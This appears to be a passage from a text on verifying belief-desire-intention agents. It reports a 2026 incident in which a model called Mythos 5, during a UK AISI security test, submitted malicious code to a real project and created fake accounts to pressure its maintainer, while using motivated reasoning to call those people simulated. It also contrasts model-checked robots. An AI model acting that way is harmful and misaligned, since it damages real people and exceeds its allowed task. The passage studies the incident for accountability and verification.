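Sometimes an agent's apparent false belief does not explain the harm it does. In July 2026, Anthropic's language model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, while stating in its reasoning that such people were simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces an investigation of the causes, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often answered that an attack would harm a real person. A false belief therefore did not explain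 its conduct. Its invalid arguments about the maintainer all supported the conclusion that he or she was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and it resembles the way the shipowner persuaded himself that his ship was safe.

Model checking shows, before a verified agent is used, whether a different belief would change what it does. For example, the proof about the obstacle robot establishes that the robot would have issued the command to stop if it had believed there was an obstacle. No equivalent proof existed for Mythos 5, so researchers had to find out after the attack whether a different belief would have changed its actions.

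A BDI agent can reasonably be called "innocent" of a bad outcome if the verified property required the right action, since the outcome then suggests a fault in the agent's beliefs or in the control system. If a robot hits a wall, an investigator can start with its log. If the log contains a "stop" command, the command may have come too late or the brakes may have failed. If the log contains no belief that there was an obstacle, the investigator should ask the people who approved the camera and the abstraction engine what they knew about how often these fail.
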